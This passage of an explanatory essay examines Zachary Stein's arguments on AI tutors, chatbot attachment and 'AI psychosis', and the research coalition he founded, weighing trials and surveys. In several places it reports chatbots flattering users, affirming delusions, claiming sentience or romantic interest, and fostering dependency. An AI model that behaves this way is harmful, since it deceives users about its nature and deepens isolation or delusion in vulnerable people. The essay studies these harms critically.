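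Rutt objected that civilization advances partly by letting people forget things. Someone building a website to sell roses doesn't need to know how a processor works. Stein agreed that the question is which skills to hand over.

The personhood argument would still apply even if AI tutors taught every skill perfectly. Stein grants that a robot nanny might teach a child three languages and prevent more burns from the stove than a human nanny would. He worries about how a child raised that way would understand other people at 18. Test scores therefore can't confirm or refute his argument.

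### Two mathematics tutors

Stein is open to AI in education. He told Hagens that machine learning could run his network of learning hubs, as long as the software never poses as a human.

Stein's clearest rules for AI tutors come from *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis*, a conversation the Center for Humane Technology released in January 2026. The centre, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, summarized them in *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*. Under these rules, a tutor should cover one subject, give no life advice, and be boring by design so that it is never more engaging than real people. It can track progress, but praise should come from humans. Stein had earlier said on The Jim Rutt Show that AI tutors should avoid the first person, keep reminding pupils that they are machines and can be wrong, and serve the pupil's interests. His 2024 paper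 proposes a minimum age of 18 for AI that closely imitates a person.

Suppose a 12-year-old is working out 3/4 − 1/3. She subtracts the top numbers and the bottom numbers and gets 2/1, or 2. A tutor built to Stein's rules shows her a bar with three quarters shaded and asks whether taking some away could leave two whole bars. When she sees that it couldn't, the program divides the bar into twelfths, and she finds that 9/12 − 4/12 = 5/12. After several more correct answers, it sends her teacher a note that she can now use common denominators, and the session ends. The next morning, the teacher tells her she has done well. If she types during the session that her friends have been laughing at her, the program replies that it only covers fractions and suggests an adult she could talk to.

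A companion might use the same bar and the same twelfths, but it has a name and a cheerful voice, and it tells her it is proud of her. It asks about the friends, offers advice, and brings them up again the next day. She stays for an hour after finishing her homework.

Both girls could get full marks on Friday's fractions test, but Stein cares about whom each of them will go to the next time something goes wrong. He also leaves the praise to the teacher since, as he told Rutt, a parent's attention means something to a child partly because it is limited, whereas a machine's is not.

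The rules have drawbacks. Pupils may not bother with a boring tutor, and a girl who has no adult she trusts gets little from the advice to find one. The note to the teacher also turns every exercise into a small test, which again raises Stein's old question about what schools do with scores.

### A trial in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a randomized trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers were to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot meant to lead pupils through a problem, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, for a total of up to 12 hours. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 24 classes in each group and 1,637 pupils at the end.

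Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, counting every pupil whether or not they used Gemini. That would move an average pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 60th percentile. Ghahramani (2026), announcing the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, put the gain at more than a year of typical progress, with stronger pupils gaining most. The estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range from about 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, though the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

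The result is relevant to the worry about lost skills because it counts against any claim that AI tutoring must leave pupils knowing less. But it does not support replacing teachers, because teachers ran the lessons. Google compared a teacher with Gemini to a teacher without it, and Stein's rules allow a teacher to use Gemini if the software is plain enough.

The scores don't show whether pupils came to trust the tutor over their teachers. To test this, researchers could give some classes a plain tutor and others a friendly one with the same lessons, have both tutors give the same wrong answer, and count how many pupils stick to it after the teacher corrects them. A year later, they could check which pupils still take their questions to adults. If the friendly tutor made no difference to either result, Stein's account of how children come to treat a machine as an authority would be hard to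 defend.

His claim about a whole generation is much harder to test, because he says the damage would stay invisible until it was too late. He therefore wants companies to prove their products are safe for children before selling them. That seems a fair demand for an AI companion that tells a 12-year-old it is proud of her, but it is less compelling for a fractions program that a teacher supervises, since that design already removes most of what he fears.

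### Where teachers are scarce

Rutt argued for AI tutors from his own schooling, in which he had one superb biology teacher and several hopeless ones. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, he argued, every child could have something close to the best teacher, and children in the worst schools would gain most. Stein answered that he would rather use technology to produce more teachers like Rutt's biology teacher, who he said was impressive partly because he was a real adult who had made a life for himself.

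He had also warned Hagens that companies would target poor families in particular, by arguing that it was irresponsible to deny their children an AI tutor. He wanted an emergency education act instead, to put more teachers in schools and regulate the technology there, with spending on the scale that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The United States could afford that, but Sierra Leone probably couldn't. Training teachers also takes years in any country, and pupils who need to learn fractions now will have left school before the new teachers are ready.

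There is little evidence, though, that AI helps the worst-off most. The stronger pupils gained most in Sierra Leone. Education researcher Justin Reich argues in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026) that gains from new classroom technology are usually modest and tend to favour affluent schools.

Stein's objection to replacing teachers has little force where a school has no mathematics teacher and the only alternative to an AI tutor is nothing. His rules could still apply, since the person who gives the praise doesn't need to know fractions or even be an adult. Stein likes the old one-room schoolhouse because its older pupils taught the younger ones. In the same way, a 15-year-old could sit beside a 12-year-old while she works on fractions.

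## Chatbots, attachment and the research coalition

The friendly tutor that remembers a child's quarrels falls under a broader argument about chatbots that Stein made in his interview with the Center for Humane Technology, released on 21 January 2026. He thinks companies are building products that exploit the attachment system, the psychological system that bonds people, first of all infants, to those they turn to for safety and comfort. He calls this attachment hacking.

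### From attention to attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued in the mid-twentieth century that infants evolved to stay close to a caregiver because babies left alone tended to die. A toddler in an unfamiliar room will play while her mother is there, stop when she leaves and run to her when she comes back. According to the Center for Humane Technology's summary of Stein's account, these early bonds also teach children to understand what other people think and feel, and become the template for later relationships. Stein calls the quality of these early bonds "the main predictor of your mental health".

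Most of this is ordinary developmental psychology, the field Stein trained in, but "main predictor" is too strong. In 2010 the psychologist Pasco Fearon and colleagues pooled 69 samples of children and found that those who were insecurely attached had more behaviour problems, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This difference is real but modest, and genes, poverty and illness matter too.

Stein thinks exploiting people's attachment is worse than exploiting their attention, which is what social media did, because attachment is about who they are and not just where they focus. Someone who watches videos all evening loses an evening, but someone who makes a chatbot their closest confidant may stop taking their troubles to friends, which weakens those friendships. They also get less practice at dealing with people who are busy or annoyed, because the chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees.

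This is plausible for a person who has bonded with a chatbot. That doesn't mean attachment hacking does more harm overall, which also depends on how many people form such bonds, and social media reaches almost everyone with a phone. The word "hacking" is also misleading if it suggests that somebody planned it. Researchers at Stanford University found that most people offered a choice of AI response styles preferred the flattering one because it made them feel most understood. A company that trained its chatbot on what users liked could end up exploiting attachment without meaning to.

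### The harm below the threshold

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or breakdowns linked to long chatbot use. Stein thinks these cases distract from a much more common harm he calls subclinical attachment disorders, in which "you prefer to have intimate relationships with machines rather than humans", whether friends, partners or parents. People with these disorders keep their jobs and never see a psychiatrist, so nobody counts them.

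The reasoning is sound in principle, since a small harm to a hundred million people can outweigh a terrible one to a few thousand. But Stein needs some way to measure the small harm. Psychiatrists use "attachment disorder" for rare conditions in children who have suffered severe neglect, and they have not agreed on a milder version for adults attached to chatbots. In 2009 Stein himself criticized developmental psychologists for using poorly checked tests on individuals. By that standard, it is too early to say that millions of people have this disorder.

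Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill who later became Stein's partner in the coalition, has come closest to a count. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), he surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. More than half of them used chatbots, and in a typical classroom two to four children said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

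That is a lot of children, perhaps one in ten. But a 12-year-old whose classmates bully her has a sensible reason to say yes, and her answer can't show whether the chatbot caused her preference or she turned to it because of the bullying. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same children before they started using chatbots and again a year or two later.

### Teddy bears

Stein distinguishes AI companions from the toys children have always confided in. A teddy bear, he says, helps a child calm herself while her mother is away, and so helps her learn to manage alone. The bear never talks back or tries to convince her that it is real. He says a healthy child asked to choose between the bear and her mother will choose her mother. In his view, an adult with an AI companion has gone back to needing a teddy bear, but the AI does the soothing for them.

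Stein is right that a chatbot differs from a teddy bear because it talks back. A child makes up what the bear says, but a chatbot generates its own replies, and the company behind it has an interest in keeping the conversation going. His argument about adults is weaker. Adults calm themselves by phoning a sister or walking the dog, and attachment theorists regard relying on others as normal at any age. Stein would have to show that relying on a chatbot makes people worse at relying on anyone else.

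A therapist who replied to the centre's summary thought Stein had missed the more important difference, which is that a child with a teddy bear still has a family around her, while an AI companion often stands in for the family. On this view, loneliness came first and the companions are its "symptom and accelerant". If so, the same chatbot could be harmless to a well-loved child and bad for an isolated one, and averaging the effects on both would hide the difference.

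### A mind that isn't there

Stein's most speculative claim is about how chatbots might cause psychosis. When people talk, they constantly guess at each other's thoughts (does she really want to come, or is she being polite?) and correct their guesses as they go. Stein attributes this to mirror neurons. With a chatbot, he says, these guesses can't be right or wrong, because "there is no internal state of an LLM" (large language model). He hypothesizes that spending hours a day modelling a mind that isn't there can disrupt the system people use to test reality, and so bring on psychosis-like states in people who have never had them.

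The neuroscience is doubtful. In the 1990s, researchers in Parma found cells in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw someone else do so. Some scientists later credited such cells with empathy, language and the understanding of other minds. Gregory Hickok attacked these claims in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014), noting, for example, that people can understand actions they cannot perform. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that the cells probably help people tell one bodily movement from another, but found little evidence that they help in working out intentions. Guessing whether a friend is being polite depends heavily on other parts of the brain. Stein could keep the rest of his hypothesis without mirror neurons, but he would lose the biological explanation that makes it sound established.

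The claim that a language model has no internal states is also wrong, taken literally. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of their Claude models that corresponded to flattery. When they amplified this pattern, the model heaped undeserved praise on a user. So there are facts about what is going on inside a chatbot, and a user can be mistaken about them. This doesn't settle whether a model feels anything, because representing pride is not the same as being proud. Stein needs only the narrower claim that nobody has good reason to think a feeling lies behind the words "I'm proud of you".

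Another difficulty is that novelists spend years imagining minds that don't exist, and they don't usually become psychotic. Unlike a novelist's characters, a chatbot answers, which suggests a simpler explanation. A user mentions an odd idea, the chatbot agrees because its training rewarded pleasing people, and the user comes back with a bolder version. After a few hundred of these exchanges, the user is convinced the idea is true.

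Researchers could compare the two explanations using harmless false beliefs, such as a made-up rule for predicting coin tosses. They would give some people a warm, humanlike chatbot that disagrees with them and others a flat, mechanical one that always agrees. If Stein is right, the warm chatbot should do more to weaken people's ability to tell what is real, while the simpler explanation predicts that the agreeable chatbot will.

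### Do people really become attached to chatbots?

All this assumes that people form true attachments to chatbots. A review led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University casts doubt on that. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* that the researchers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that they established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

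They used a strict definition. In an attachment bond, a person

- wants to stay close to the other,
- turns to the other for comfort in distress (a safe haven),
- relies on the other as a base from which to explore the world (a secure base), and
- suffers when separated.

Someone who likes a chatbot, or talks to it every night, is addicted only if they lose control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of their life, or continue despite real harm.

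The review team doesn't claim to have found every study, because the original search logs hadn't survived and it had to check its sources again. The 12 studies are also spread across robots, scripted chatbots and language models, so there is little evidence about any one of them. Failing to establish attachment on this evidence doesn't show that it doesn't happen. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users described something close to grief, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. That looks like separation distress, and many people clearly use chatbots as a safe haven. The secure base is the hardest of the four to find, and it matters most here because a bond that sends people back out into the world is the kind Stein would welcome.

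Experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. This is good evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short run. Stein can accept this, since he thinks the relief is what draws people in.

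The longer trials are less encouraging. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

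Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Stein's claim, reported in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and heavy use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. So designers can apparently increase or decrease attachment, as Stein says. But a lack of benefit is much less serious than the lasting damage he predicts, and no trial has run long enough to look for such damage.

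### Leaving a chatbot

Stein thinks that if the bond is real, the usual treatment for bad digital habits won't work. He compares attention hacking to substance abuse, which people can treat by cutting off the supply, but thinks attachment hacking is more like a bad relationship. The user has to accept that someone they loved was an illusion, and that conversations with the chatbot shaped part of who they have become. Stein therefore advises families to avoid ultimatums, stay in touch even when it is frightening, point out the manipulation gradually, and expect a period of grief.

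Stein admits that nobody has an established treatment, and this advice comes from analogy. It is probably good advice for a man who has withdrawn from his wife to talk to a chatbot. It would be dangerous as the only treatment for someone who believes he can fly, because he needs to see a doctor that day. The contrast with addiction is also too sharp, because people can both love a chatbot and be unable to stop using it.

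### The "moral panic" charge

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, called the concern over AI psychosis a "moral panic" and compared it to the earlier alarm over social media. AI companies have argued more mildly that the headlines describe rare cases, which they can fix by adjusting the models.

Sacks has a point about headlines, which can't show how common something is. OpenAI's own figures help a little. In October 2025 the company estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With around 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. According to Eck (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, told Congress that over a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning.

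These large numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. Torous also said that millions of Americans get some support from AI. The figures don't clearly support Stein's view that quiet attachment is far more common than psychosis. OpenAI counted only about twice as many attached users as users showing signs of psychosis, though a looser definition of attachment would have raised that number considerably.

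Chat logs are better evidence of what happens in conversations that harm users. SPIRALS, a Stanford research group, studies how chatbot conversations cause harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

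This makes "moral panic" a poor description, because a product that repeatedly tells a deluded person it is conscious has a fault, however few people encounter it. It also gives Stein some support, since romance and apparent sentience are what he means by anthropomorphic AI. But the study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. It is also unclear whether long conversations produce the romance or the romance keeps people talking.

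### The coalition

Stein responded to the shortage of evidence by helping to organize its collection. According to SmarterArticles, which cites the coalition's own literature review, he began discussing a coalition in September 2025 with Prinstein, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and the Human Change Foundation. By the January interview, Stein had analyzed dozens of cases, reading transcripts and interviewing the people affected. The Center for Humane Technology was also directing listeners to a website where they could submit more cases.

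The coalition launched publicly in February 2026 under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. Fairplay (2026), an American nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, announced on 20 February that it was joining and identified Stein as the coalition's founder. The other partners were UNC and Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation.

By October the group was calling itself the AI Psychological Research Coalition. It kept the same founder and partners. Dropping "Harms" made the name more neutral, but the coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) still has "AI's Psychological Harms" in its title.

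That release followed the coalition's first conference, held at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. It was by invitation only, and the organizers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Speakers included the former US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. As SmarterArticles reports, the participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

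1. mental illness, including crises and deaths
2. cognitive functioning, including learning
3. social functioning, including attachment and relationships
4. inner processes such as emotion regulation and identity
5. overreliance and dependency
6. epistemology and information
7. human development, especially in children and adolescents

AI psychosis belongs mostly to the first area and Stein's attachment argument to the third, so the agenda is much broader than his theory. The participants also planned shared research infrastructure and a "living" literature review, updated with new evidence.

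In the same month, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covered a paper that researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London wrote for *JMIR Mental Health*. The researchers linked emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment" and self-harm, as well as to short-term relief from loneliness. Her article doesn't mention the coalition, and the paper is apparently separate from the existing literature review. Impram and Szabo would presumably ask what the underlying studies had measured before accepting the term "addiction-like attachment".

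### What the cases can show

The coalition invites adults to fill in an anonymous form, which takes 10 to 15 minutes, about significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. People who felt fine after long use of a chatbot have little reason to respond, so the collection can't show how common harm is. It also leaves out direct reports from children, the group Stein worries about most. Anonymity makes people more willing to talk, but their accounts are harder to check against medical records as a result.

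Collections like this can still be valuable. Around 1961, doctors identified the danger of thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women, partly from individual cases, because the limb defects it caused were otherwise so rare. A sudden delusion about a chatbot in someone with no history of mental illness is unusual enough to stand out in the same way. But people drift away from their friends all the time, with or without AI. Case reports are thus worst at detecting the quiet harm that Stein considers the most important, and for that the coalition will need comparison groups. (Studies showing benefits can have the same problem. In one survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 percent reported at least moderate social support from it, but students who had got nothing out of the app had probably stopped using it.)

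The coalition describes its review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Fairplay lobbies for laws on AI and children, and the conference included the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers sue technology companies. The coalition also plans to coordinate funding and public relations support for research teams and policy groups. A researcher who found that companion chatbots did teenagers no harm might reasonably wonder whether the coalition would welcome the result.

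The argument for working this way is that research on social media took years, and children grew up in the meantime. Prinstein (2025) made a similar choice when he cited preprints and preliminary data in Senate testimony because he thought policy couldn't wait. Urgency can justify a cautious rule for products aimed at children, but it doesn't make preliminary findings more certain. The coalition could protect its research by registering studies in advance and committing to publish results even if they disappoint its partners.

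AI companies also have a stake in the answers, and they hold the conversation logs, so independence from campaigners would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial of its own product. The Center for Humane Technology is asking researchers what data they need so it can propose independent ways of getting access. With a random sample of users who agreed to share their logs, researchers could look for people who never fill in a form, including those the chatbot helped.
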